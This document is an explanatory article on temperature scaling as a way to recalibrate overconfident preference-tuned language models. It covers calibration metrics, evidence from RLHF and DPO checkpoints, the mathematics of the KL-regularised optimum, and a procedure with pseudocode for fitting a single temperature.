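# Temperature Scaling for Recalibrating Preference-Tuned Language Models

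## Confidence, calibration and the effect of preference training

Temperature scaling is a method for correcting the probabilities that a trained model assigns to its answers. It divides the model's raw scores by one positive number, the temperature, before they are converted to probabilities. A temperature above 1 lowers the probability of the favoured answer and a temperature below 1 raises it, but neither changes which answer is most probable. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace the idea to 1958, when the statistician David Cox used an equivalent adjustment to test whether probability forecasts were sound. Chuan Guo and colleagues made it a standard tool for neural networks with *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), after finding that newer networks made fewer errors than older ones but gave less reliable probabilities. Similarly, training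 language models on human preferences makes them more useful but usually leaves them overconfident.

### From scores to probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that sum to 1. With a temperature $T$ it reads

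$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}},$$

and $T = 1$ leaves the model as its developers trained it.

Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, and its logits for A, B, C and D are 4, 2, 1 and 0. At $T = 1$ the exponentials are 54.6, 7.4, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 65.7, so A's probability is 54.6/65.7, or 83.1%. At $T = 2$ the logits are halved to 2, 1, 0.5 and 0, and A's probability falls to 57.9%.

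| Temperature | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 83.1% | 11.2% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 57.9% | 21.3% | 12.9% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 37.5% | 25.1% | 20.6% | 16.8% |

The options are in the same order in every row, but the odds between them change with temperature. A is 7.4 times as probable as B at $T = 1$ and 2.7 times as probable at $T = 2$, which is the square root of 7.4. In general, a temperature of $T$ raises all such odds to the power $1/T$. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the top option approaches 100%, and as $T$ grows, the probabilities of all four options approach 25%. Because only the odds matter, temperature scaling doesn't require the logits. Mattei and Loureiro show that rescaling the logarithms of the probabilities gives exactly the same result.

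Most people know temperature as a setting for randomness. A chat model usually draws its next token at random from the softmax probabilities, and the user or developer changes the text by picking a temperature to taste, without needing to know the right answer. In the example, the model would draw A 98 times in 100 at $T = 0.5$ and fewer than 4 times in 10 at $T = 5$. Calibration uses the same formula but keeps the chosen answer and changes only the probability reported with it. This temperature comes from comparing the model's probabilities with known correct answers. A system can do both at once, for instance by drawing its text at $T = 0.7$ and computing its reported confidence at $T = 2$. A good value for one purpose can't be inferred from a good value for the other.

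### Measuring calibration

Confidence is the probability a model assigns to the answer it gives. For a multiple-choice question, researchers commonly take the probabilities of the four letters, rescale them to sum to 1, and read off the largest. A model is calibrated when confidence matches accuracy at every level: of all the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70% are right. Formally, with $\hat{Y}$ the model's answer, $\hat{P}$ its confidence and $Y$ the correct answer,

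$$\Pr(Y = \hat{Y} \mid \hat{P} = \beta) = \beta \quad \text{for all } \beta \in [0,1].$$

Calibration is a property of a model on a set of questions, because a single answer is either right or wrong. A model that is calibrated on one set may not be calibrated on another.

To draw a reliability diagram, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of equal width, and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, while an overconfident model's points fall below it. With four options, the largest probability is at least 25%, so the two lowest of ten bins are empty.

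Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Suppose a model's 100 answers fall into two confidence bins. The model gives 60 answers with 95% confidence and gets 48 right, an accuracy of 80% and a gap of 0.15. It gives the other 40 with 60% confidence and gets 22 right, an accuracy of 55% and a gap of 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. The formula ignores the sign of each gap. If the model had got 26 of the 40 right, it would have been underconfident in that bin by 0.05, and the ECE would still be 0.11.

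Two other measures score every answer separately and need no bins. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. It is also the usual loss for fitting a temperature, and the lettered example shows why it can be used this way. If A is correct, the NLL is lowest at low temperatures, rising from 0.02 at $T = 0.5$ to 0.19 at $T = 1$ and 0.55 at $T = 2$. If B is correct, it falls from 4.02 to 2.19 and 1.55 over the same temperatures, so low temperatures are penalized heavily. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. It cannot exceed 1, whereas the NLL grows without limit as the probability of the correct answer approaches zero, so a few very confident errors affect the NLL far more than the Brier score.

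A useless forecast can still have a low ECE. The table below gives scores for three ways of assigning confidence to the same 100 answers, treating each confidence value as a forecast of whether the answer is right.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 60%, as in the example | 0.11 | 0.2095 | 0.661 |
| 80% and 55%, matching each bin's accuracy | 0 | 0.1950 | 0.575 |
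| 70% for every answer | 0 | 0.2100 | 0.611 |

The flat 70% is perfectly calibrated, since 70 of the 100 answers are right, but it no longer separates the more reliable answers from the less reliable ones. ECE gives it the same score as the much better forecast in the row above, and its Brier score is slightly worse than that of the overconfident original. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) illustrates the problem with rain forecasts. Someone who announces the long-run average chance of rain every day is calibrated but gives little help in planning a particular day.

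The NLL and the Brier score avoid this because they are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by reporting the true probabilities. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) describes how any such score splits into a calibration error and a refinement term, which measures how well the forecasts separate likely outcomes from unlikely ones. For the original forecast above, the calibration part of the Brier score is 0.6 × 0.15² + 0.4 × 0.05² = 0.0145. The remaining 0.1950 is the refinement term, which is all that is left in the second row. The flat forecast has no calibration error, but its refinement term is higher, at 0.2100.

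*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model trained only on a calibration-error loss drifted towards random guessing, with an ECE near zero despite an accuracy of 25%. Temperature scaling avoids this failure because it leaves accuracy unchanged. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that ECE can also jump when confidences shift slightly, and that for a model of fixed quality it falls as the number of test questions rises. Comparing ECE across test sets of different sizes therefore needs some care, and reporting a Brier score or NLL alongside it is a useful check.

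### What preference tuning does to a model

Pretraining produces a base model by teaching it to predict the next token of a very large body of text. Developers usually continue with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. In the next stage, preference tuning, people or other models in their place compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model to predict these judgements, then adjust the language model so that its answers receive high rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Many developers now add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks answers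 to problems such as those in mathematics. RLVR uses no human preferences, but it often comes right after preference tuning and the effects of the two are easy to confuse.

Pretraining and SFT both minimise the NLL of text, and Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that this is why base models are calibrated. A model that is 70% confident on questions it gets right 60% of the time could lower its loss by lowering that confidence, so training should remove the error wherever the correction is easy to learn. They prove part of this argument and support the rest by experiment. RLHF, DPO and RLVR apply no such pressure, and rewarding a model for favouring one answer over another tends to sharpen its probabilities. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect a model to be calibrated after preference tuning, though it does not rule this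 out.

### The evidence that calibration gets worse

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made this observation widely known with two reliability diagrams. Both show GPT-4 on the same subset of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The pretrained model's accuracy closely matches its confidence, but after post-training the two clearly diverge. The diagrams cover only one model, before and after all of its post-training, so they cannot show which stage caused the divergence.

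Open models allow a finer comparison. The research institute Ai2 has released checkpoints from the end of each training stage of Tulu 3, its version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested these checkpoints on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, with the following results before any correction.

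| Training after pretraining | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 14.9% | 0.237 |
| SFT and DPO | 25.1% | 0.282 |
| SFT, DPO and RLVR | 25.2% | 0.282 |

DPO adds about ten percentage points to the calibration error, roughly ten times the variation between repeated data splits. The Brier score, which does not use bins, also worsens, so the increase is not an artefact of binning. The preference-tuned model's Brier score is worse than 0.25, which is what a forecaster would score by giving 50% for every answer.

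But the SFT model was already off by 14.9 points, well over half of the final error, before it had seen any preference data, so preference tuning made an existing fault worse. For the older Llama-3-8B, Luo and colleagues also measured the base model. The error rises from 9.5% for the base model to 16.2% after SFT and 23.3% for a version tuned by repeated rounds of DPO. This evidence is weaker, since models from different developers may differ in more than the stage of training.

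Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does not always worsen calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three models from the Mistral-7B family on open-ended questions, measuring confidence as the share of sampled answers with the same meaning, and found the base and SFT versions better calibrated than the DPO version. In another experiment, SFT improved calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) started with Qwen3-4B, which had already undergone reinforcement learning, and trained copies of it with SFT, reinforcement learning and DPO on identical data covering the test tasks. The SFT copy reached an ECE of 3.4%, while the other two remained miscalibrated. A plausible explanation is that SFT calibrates a model on the kind of data it trains on, so training on general conversations does not ensure good calibration on medical exam questions. The experiments differ in too many ways to confirm this.

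Reinforcement learning on checkable answers changed the ECE by less than a tenth of a point in the MedMCQA figures, but other measurements suggest it can harm calibration. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) counts wrong answers given with high confidence. For the same Tulu 3 models, their share peaks after RLVR at 3.83%, which is 37% higher than after DPO and 13.7 times the base model's rate. Because ECE is an average gap, it can stay the same while the most confident errors become more common. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) likewise reports that Qwen3-8B became more confident and worse calibrated during such training, though the test used only one small set of competition problems.

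The measured loss of calibration also depends on the model and the prompt. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six base models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU. Accuracy rose and calibration worsened in all six, but the final ECE ranged from 10.9% for Llama 3.1 70B to 42.1% for Gemma 3 4B. These figures are not directly comparable with those for MedMCQA, because the paper scores all four options rather than only the chosen one. Part of the error came from the chat template, the formatting that marks who is speaking in a conversation. The ECE of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 6.6% to 11.8% after tuning, then to 16.7% when the template was applied, so the template added almost as much error as the tuning did.

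Studies of repairing calibration also tend to pick models that need repair. Xiao and colleagues chose four preference-tuned models with calibration errors between 14.2% and 20.1%, and left out Meta's own Llama-3.1-8B partly because it was decently calibrated in their tests. The direction of the effect is well supported across model families, but its size has to be measured for each model, with the questions and prompt format people will use.

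## Why one temperature undoes part of the overconfidence

If preference tuning had multiplied all of a model's logits by 2.5, dividing them by 2.5 would restore the original probabilities. Dividing by a single number would not fully reverse any other change to the logits. How well a single temperature can work therefore depends on how much of the change is uniform scaling. The mathematics of RLHF gives a reason to expect some scaling, along with other changes that no temperature can reverse.

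### The distribution that preference training aims for

In RLHF, developers want answers with a high reward, but they also want the model to stay close to its starting point, since a reward model is unreliable on text unlike its training data. They measure the distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting model's probability for answer $y$ to a given question and $\pi(y)$ is the probability under the model in training. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The starting model is usually the SFT model, but it is simpler to treat it as the base model here, and the algebra is the same. Training then maximises

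$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO, derives the best possible $\pi$ in a few lines. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ gives a quantity to minimise:

$$\sum_y \pi(y) \left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - \frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right] = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

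The values $\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$ don't sum to 1, but dividing them by their total $Z$ gives a proper distribution, $\pi^*$. The quantity to minimise then equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z$. Since $Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, the minimum comes when the divergence is zero, so the optimum is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Each base probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. At $\beta = 0.1$, a reward advantage of 0.2 multiplies one answer's odds against another by $e^2$, or about 7.4. Halving $\beta$ squares this factor. DPO trains the model toward a distribution of the same form.

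*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) interprets this formula as a Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. On that reading, the tuned probabilities would be trustworthy if $e^{r/\beta}$ measured how strongly the reward indicates that an answer is correct. But reward models predict which answer people will like, and developers choose $\beta$ for the quality of the resulting text, so neither the reward nor $\beta$ ties this factor to correctness.

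### Splitting the reward

Suppose that part of the reward follows the base model's own log-probability:

$$r(y) = \alpha \log \pi_0(y) + s(y).$$

The weight $\alpha$ is positive if the reward tends to favour answers that the base model already considered likely, and the remainder $s(y)$ is everything else. One can always write a reward this way, so the split assumes nothing by itself. Substituting it into the optimum gives

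$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{s(y)/\beta}.$$

The base probabilities now carry the exponent $1 + \alpha/\beta$, which is the same as multiplying the base model's logits by that number. A temperature of $T = 1 + \alpha/\beta$ brings the exponent back to 1:

$$\pi^*(y)^{1/T} \propto \pi_0(y)\; e^{s(y)/(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

The remainder shrinks by the same factor but doesn't disappear. The scaled model is the one that training on $s$ alone would have produced with a penalty of $\alpha + \beta$ instead of $\beta$. This holds for single-token answers, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. For longer answers, the exponent applies to the probability of the whole text, whereas ordinary temperature scaling adjusts each token's distribution separately.

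Suppose the base model gives a question's four options probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, and $\alpha/\beta$ is 1.5. The base probabilities are then raised to the power 2.5. The table also covers two cases in which the remainder adds 1 or 3 to the tuned logit of option B.

| Model | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% | 5.0% |
| Tuned, no remainder | 75.1% | 20.9% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
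| The same at $T = 2.5$ | 50.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% | 5.0% |
| Tuned, 1 added to B's logit | 55.2% | 41.9% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| The same at $T = 2.5$ | 43.6% | 39.0% | 13.1% | 4.4% |
| Tuned, 3 added to B's logit | 15.0% | 84.2% | 0.7% | 0.05% |
| The same at $T = 2.5$ | 29.5% | 58.7% | 8.8% | 2.9% |

Without a remainder, the temperature recovers the base model's probabilities exactly. With 1 added to B, the scaled probabilities are close to the base model's, but B is nine percentage points too high. With 3 added, B becomes the top answer, and scaling lowers its probability from 84.2% to 58.7%, which is almost twice what the base model gave it. Any addition above 1.28 puts B ahead of A, and no temperature can reverse that order. With 3 added, a temperature of about 18 would bring B down to 30%, but on a question without a remainder it would leave A at 29% instead of 50%.

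Recovering the base model's probabilities does not guarantee good calibration. On the medical questions described earlier, the base version of Llama-3-8B already had a calibration error of 9.5%, which an exact reversal would restore. The remainder can also be useful. If the reward favours correct answers for reasons the base model missed, accuracy rises and the tuned model should be more confident than the base model was. The best temperature for calibration may therefore differ from $1 + \alpha/\beta$, which is one reason to fit it to labelled answers.

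### Evidence for a common exponent

The first evidence that one temperature could recalibrate an RLHF model came from Anthropic. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) mainly studied base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on lettered multiple-choice questions from collections such as BIG-Bench and MMLU. In a quick side experiment, the researchers also tested models trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. These appeared very miscalibrated, but setting $T = 2.5$ largely corrected the problem on three evaluations.

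The same temperature, 2.5, worked on all three models, as one would expect if training had raised the base probabilities to a common power. In the notation above, it corresponds to $\alpha/\beta = 1.5$ and a small remainder. Kadavath and colleagues also noted that in earlier work on gender bias, RLHF models scored much like a base model run at a lower temperature. But they warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways a temperature couldn't fix. Developers now put models through several further stages of training, so 2.5 shouldn't serve as a default.

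Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, provide more direct evidence that $\alpha$ is positive. Psychologists have long found that people prefer text that is familiar and easy to process, and the researchers argue that this taste enters the preference data as a "typicality bias". To test this, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters score each response's correctness and overall helpfulness separately. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness scores and checked whether raters found the more typical response more helpful. They measured typicality by the average log-probability per token under a base model.

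The estimated $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. A response one standard deviation above average in relative typicality was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to win the comparison than a response one standard deviation below. When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and controlled statistically for correctness, the estimates fell to between 0.46 and 0.49. They also examined four other preference datasets with five smaller base models, and the preferred response was the more probable one in roughly 54% to 62% of pairs. This result is weaker evidence because the comparison doesn't control for correctness, and better answers may simply be more probable. In one of the four datasets, the judgements also came from GPT-4 instead of people.

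These estimates support the sign of $\alpha$, but we can't use them to predict a temperature. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. With an $\alpha$ of 0.57, those values would imply temperatures between 6.7 and 58, far above the 2.5 that worked for Kadavath and colleagues. Part of the mismatch arises because the formula uses the log-probability of a whole answer, while the estimate uses an average per token. The two are the same for a single letter, but a preference for typical prose in long responses may not carry over to a choice between four letters.

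On factual questions, $\alpha$ could also be positive because answers that are more probable under a good base model are more often correct. A reward model that scores correct answers higher will therefore tend to favour answers the base model already made probable. That would stretch the logits even if the raters had no bias.

Pure stretching can't affect accuracy, so changes in accuracy are evidence that post-training does something more. Accuracy rose in all six model pairs that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested on MMLU. In *The Alignment Paradox*, tuning lowered accuracy by 7.6 to 10.7 percentage points across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models answering 22,267 short factual questions. In the same comparison, the ECE of LLaMA-3.1-8B rose from 1.8% to 26.2%. Some of these changes come from supervised fine-tuning and perhaps from prompt format, so they can't all be attributed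 to preference training. Still, post-training clearly changes which answers rank highest, and a temperature can't undo that.

### Training that misses the optimum

The derivation describes the best solution to the training objective, which actual training may not reach. A run may end too early, or it may sharpen the model more than the formula predicts.

*The Alignment Paradox* argues on theoretical grounds that standard preference objectives can push the gap between two answers' logits towards infinity. In DPO, for example, the dataset often contains only one judgement for each pair of answers, and the loss keeps falling as the model widens the gap between the preferred answer and the rejected one. The paper tests a modified version of DPO that caps the gap at a level that depends on the model's uncertainty. When Mistral-7B was trained for several passes over the data, the cap reduced high-confidence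 errors by up to 35.3% compared with standard DPO. A model's sharpness therefore depends partly on how long it is trained, so $\alpha$ and $\beta$ alone can't determine the right temperature.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another way a limited model can miss the target. It considers training in which an answer is either valid or invalid. Ideally, training would remove the invalid answers and keep the base model's relative probabilities among the valid ones. The paper predicts that if the network can't represent that distribution, a small $\beta$ will drive training towards a model that concentrates on fewer and fewer valid answers, even though the KL penalty is meant to preserve the base model's variety. The prediction is qualitative, and the paper gives no figure for the size of the effect.

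Some logit gaps in finished models are extreme. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to choose at random among equally likely options. More than 94% of calls returned the same option, and on some prompts the leading logit was more than 14 units above the next. A gap of 14 means odds of 1.2 million to one. Reducing those odds to two to one would take a temperature of about 20, which is higher than commercial interfaces allow. *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites findings that this collapse worsens with every stage of post-training.

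Random choice is a different task from answering factual questions, so these results don't measure calibration in the usual sense. But a moderate exponent doesn't easily explain them. If a base model spreads its probability fairly evenly over the options, raising those probabilities to the power 2.5 leaves them fairly even. A gap of 14 would have to come from the remainder or from training that overshot.

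### Other proposed causes

Xiao and colleagues attribute overconfidence to "preference collapse", in which a model favours the preferred answer more strongly than the share of people who prefer it warrants. They suggest that this spreads to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not it is right.

Slocum and colleagues prove that the optimum derived above already produces such a collapse. If a share $p$ of raters prefers one of two answers, a reward model fitted to their judgements gives the two answers rewards that differ by $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Training then multiplies the odds between them by $\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$. If the base model gives both answers equal probability and $\beta$ is 0.1, an 80% majority among raters becomes a probability of 99.9999%, and even a 55% majority becomes 88%.

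In this special case, a temperature of $1/\beta = 10$ would restore the raters' proportions. When the base probabilities differ, the same temperature would also take their tenth roots, erasing most of what the base model had learned. Restoring the raters' proportions therefore requires a different temperature from restoring the base model's probabilities, and neither guarantees calibration. For example, an answer that 80% of raters prefer isn't necessarily right 80% of the time.

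Typicality bias concerns the data and preference collapse concerns the training objective, so both explanations can hold. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) add a third explanation, which concerns the confidence a model states in words. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test set for reward models, and attached a random confidence score to each answer, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or 0 to 3 for low. The table gives results for ArmoRM, a reward model used in RLHF, and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, which can act as a reward model because DPO training gives it an implicit reward.

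| Comparison | Choice counted | ArmoRM | Tulu-2-DPO-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer, high or low confidence | High confidence | 97% | 60% |
| Bad answer, high or low confidence | High confidence | 87% | 59% |
| Good and bad answers, no confidence given | Bad answer | 8% | 25% |
| Good answer with low confidence, bad answer with high | Bad answer | 59% | 36% |

When two answers differed only in confidence, ArmoRM almost always gave the more confident one the higher reward. The confidence scores also raised its rate of choosing the bad answer from 8% to 59%. Tulu-2-DPO-7B has a milder form of the same bias. Training against such rewards encourages a model to write "Confidence: 9" after a wrong answer. But it doesn't necessarily change the probabilities of the option letters, and a temperature fitted to those probabilities would not change the written score. The experiment therefore explains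 overconfident wording better than overconfident logits.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose another mechanism, in which instruction-tuned models are overconfident specifically when they assess their own answers. If so, part of the error depends on whether the prompt presents the answer as the model's own, and changing the prompt can reduce it without retraining. A fixed temperature can offset the average effect but won't adjust as the effect varies between prompts.

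### Two properties of the correction

These accounts disagree about why models become overconfident, but two theorems about temperature scaling hold whatever the cause. The first is that temperature scaling makes a model less certain while changing its distribution as little as possible. Mattei and Loureiro measure uncertainty by entropy, $-\sum_y p(y) \log p(y)$, which is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when all options are equally likely. Among the distributions that raise a model's entropy on a question to a chosen level, the one closest to the original by KL divergence is always a temperature-scaled version of the original. The proof requires that the original distribution has a single top option and gives no option a probability of exactly zero.

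In the four-option example, the tuned model without a remainder has an entropy of 0.68, while the base model has 1.14. Blending the tuned probabilities with an even 25% for each option can also raise the entropy to 1.14, giving 55.8%, 22.5%, 11.9% and 9.8%. This blend has a KL divergence of 0.35 from the tuned distribution, compared with 0.27 for temperature scaling at $T = 2.5$. The blend also gives D almost twice its base probability of 5%, whereas temperature scaling keeps the relative spacing of the logits.

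The same reasoning applies to a set of questions. If we fix only the average entropy, at a level above the model's own, the distributions closest to the model's use one shared temperature for every question. A single temperature is therefore the smallest correction when we know only that a model is too certain on average. The theorem doesn't determine what the entropy should be, and staying close to the tuned model preserves its mistakes along with its knowledge.

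Mattei and Loureiro also prove a theorem about accuracy. It concerns matrix scaling, a more flexible correction that replaces the logits $\mathbf{z}$ with $\mathbf{W}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}$, where $\mathbf{W}$ is a table of weights and $\mathbf{b}$ a list of offsets. With four options, this has 20 adjustable numbers instead of one. By this theorem, if such a correction never changes the top choice for any possible set of logits, it must affect the probabilities exactly as temperature scaling does. For instance, an offset in favour of B will change the top choice whenever B is close enough behind. Only additions that raise all logits equally are harmless, and these cancel in the softmax.

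Whether this restriction helps depends on the model's errors. Where 3 has been added to B's logit, subtracting 3 would restore the correct order, but temperature scaling can't do this. If tuning had made a model favour the letter B on every question, an offset would improve both accuracy and calibration. But fitting 20 numbers takes more labelled answers than fitting one, and a poor fit can make the model less accurate. Mattei and Loureiro note that matrix scaling can compete with temperature scaling when researchers carefully limit overfitting.

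They also say it is an open question why temperature scaling works so well, since even in very simple cases the ideal correction is generally nonlinear. For preference-tuned models, a common exponent on the base probabilities would partly explain this. A correction that improves on temperature scaling without ever changing the top choice has to be nonlinear in the logits, for example by using a different temperature for each input.

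## Fitting a single temperature on labelled answers

Researchers estimate the temperature a model needs from questions with known answers, because they can't work it out from the details of its preference training. They run the model on the questions once, then search for the temperature that makes its probabilities best fit the known answers. This is simplest when each question has a fixed set of options and exactly one is correct.

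### The procedure

1. Choose a prompt format and keep it fixed.
2. Run the model on every question and record the logits of the option letters at the point where it gives its answer.
3. Divide the questions at random into a calibration set and a test set.
4. Find the temperature with the lowest NLL on the calibration set.
5. On the test set, compare the NLL, Brier score, ECE and reliability diagram at $T = 1$ with those at the fitted temperature.

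Choosing the prompt format comes first because calibration depends on it. Kadavath and colleagues found that formatting affected the calibration of base models on multiple-choice questions, and that including a few solved examples in the prompt improved it. For Llama 3.1 8B, as described earlier, the chat template alone added about five percentage points of calibration error. A temperature fitted with one format corrects that format's errors, so it needs to be refitted if the format changes.

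Shuffling the options prevents a model's preference for one position from biasing the fit. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o the same four-option questions 20 times with the options in different positions, and its accuracy and confidence varied systematically. The researchers also looked for two versions of each answer token, with and without a leading space, because a model can put probability on either.

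In the last step, accuracy must be identical at both temperatures. If it isn't, there is a mistake in the code.

The search in step 4 takes a few lines. It works with the inverse temperature, $b = 1/T$.

```
# z[i][k]: logit of option k on question i
# y[i]:    index of the correct option
# n:       number of calibration questions

function slope(b):
    total = 0
    for each question i:
        p = softmax(b * z[i])
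        expected = sum over k of p[k] * z[i][k]
        total = total + expected - z[i][y[i]]
    return total / n

low, high = 0.01, 10
repeat 30 times:
    b = (low + high) / 2
    if slope(b) > 0:  high = b    # overconfident: lower b
    else:             low = b     # underconfident: raise b
T = 1 / b
```

Each repetition halves the range that can contain the answer. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) uses 30 repetitions, which here locates $b$ to within a hundred-millionth. Other standard optimisers work equally well, and the Python library scikit-learn has built-in temperature scaling. If the fitted value is at either end of the starting range, something is wrong with the data or the range is too narrow.

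### Why the search is easy

For one question with logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ and correct option $y$, the NLL at inverse temperature $b$ is

$$\ell(b) = \log \sum_j e^{b z_j} - b z_y.$$

Its first derivative is

$$\ell'(b) = \sum_j p_j z_j - z_y,$$

where $p_j$ are the scaled probabilities. This is the average logit under those probabilities, minus the logit of the correct option. The second derivative is the variance of the logits under the same probabilities, and a variance can't be negative. The loss is therefore convex in $b$: its curve never bends downwards, and neither does the average over many questions. A search can't get stuck in a false minimum.

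Mattei and Loureiro prove that the minimum is unique if the calibration set contains at least one error. Without errors, the loss keeps falling as $b$ grows, but a single wrong answer prevents this because the loss on that question grows without limit. The fitted temperature is finite only if the correct options also have higher logits, on average, than the options as a whole. A model that does no better than chance can fail this condition, in which case $T$ goes to infinity during the search.

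Multiplying the slope by $b$ gives the difference between the observed NLL and the expected NLL, which is the average loss that would result if the correct answers occurred with the model's scaled probabilities. At the minimum the slope is zero, so the two losses are equal. Statisticians call this kind of condition moment matching.

Suppose a model answers 100 two-option questions, all with 95% confidence, and gets 80 right. With two options, confidence depends only on the gap between the logits. A confidence of 95% corresponds to a gap of $\ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.944$, and a confidence of 80% to a gap of $\ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.386$. The temperature that reduces the first gap to the second is $2.944/1.386$, or about 2.12.

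| Temperature | Confidence | Observed NLL | Expected NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 0.640 | 0.199 |
| 1.5 | 87.7% | 0.524 | 0.373 |
| 2.12 | 80.0% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 72.7% | 0.515 | 0.586 |
| 5 | 64.3% | 0.559 | 0.652 |

At $T = 1$ the observed loss is more than three times the expected loss, a clear sign of overconfidence. Above $T = 2.12$ the expected loss is larger, and the model is underconfident. The observed loss is fairly flat near its minimum. At $T = 3$ it is only 0.015 higher than at the best temperature, even though confidence is seven points lower.

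### Choosing what to minimise

NLL is the usual criterion, but some researchers minimise ECE instead. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2023) proposes a third criterion, which sets the temperature so that average confidence equals accuracy. Average confidence falls steadily as the temperature rises, from 100% towards $1/K$ for $K$ options. If accuracy lies between these limits, exactly one temperature matches it, and the same halving search will find it.

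In the example above, all three criteria give 2.12. They can give different values when a model is more overconfident on some questions than on others. Suppose it answers 50 two-option questions with 99% confidence and gets 45 right, then answers 50 more with 70% confidence and gets 35 right. It is overconfident on the first group and calibrated on the second.

| Criterion | Temperature | Confidence, first group (90% right) | Confidence, second group (70% right) | NLL | Brier score | ECE |
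|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest ECE | 1 | 99.0% | 70.0% | 0.540 | 0.154 | 0.045 |
| Average confidence equals accuracy | 1.46 | 95.9% | 64.1% | 0.488 | 0.153 | 0.059 |
| Lowest NLL | 1.91 | 91.7% | 60.9% | 0.478 | 0.154 | 0.054 |

Minimising ECE leaves the model unchanged, so it still gives five wrong answers at 99% confidence. The ECE also has a second local minimum of 0.050 at a temperature of about 2.09, where a search that starts from a high temperature could stop. With real data, the ECE can also jump whenever an answer moves from one bin to another, so anyone who fits by ECE should try a grid of temperatures.

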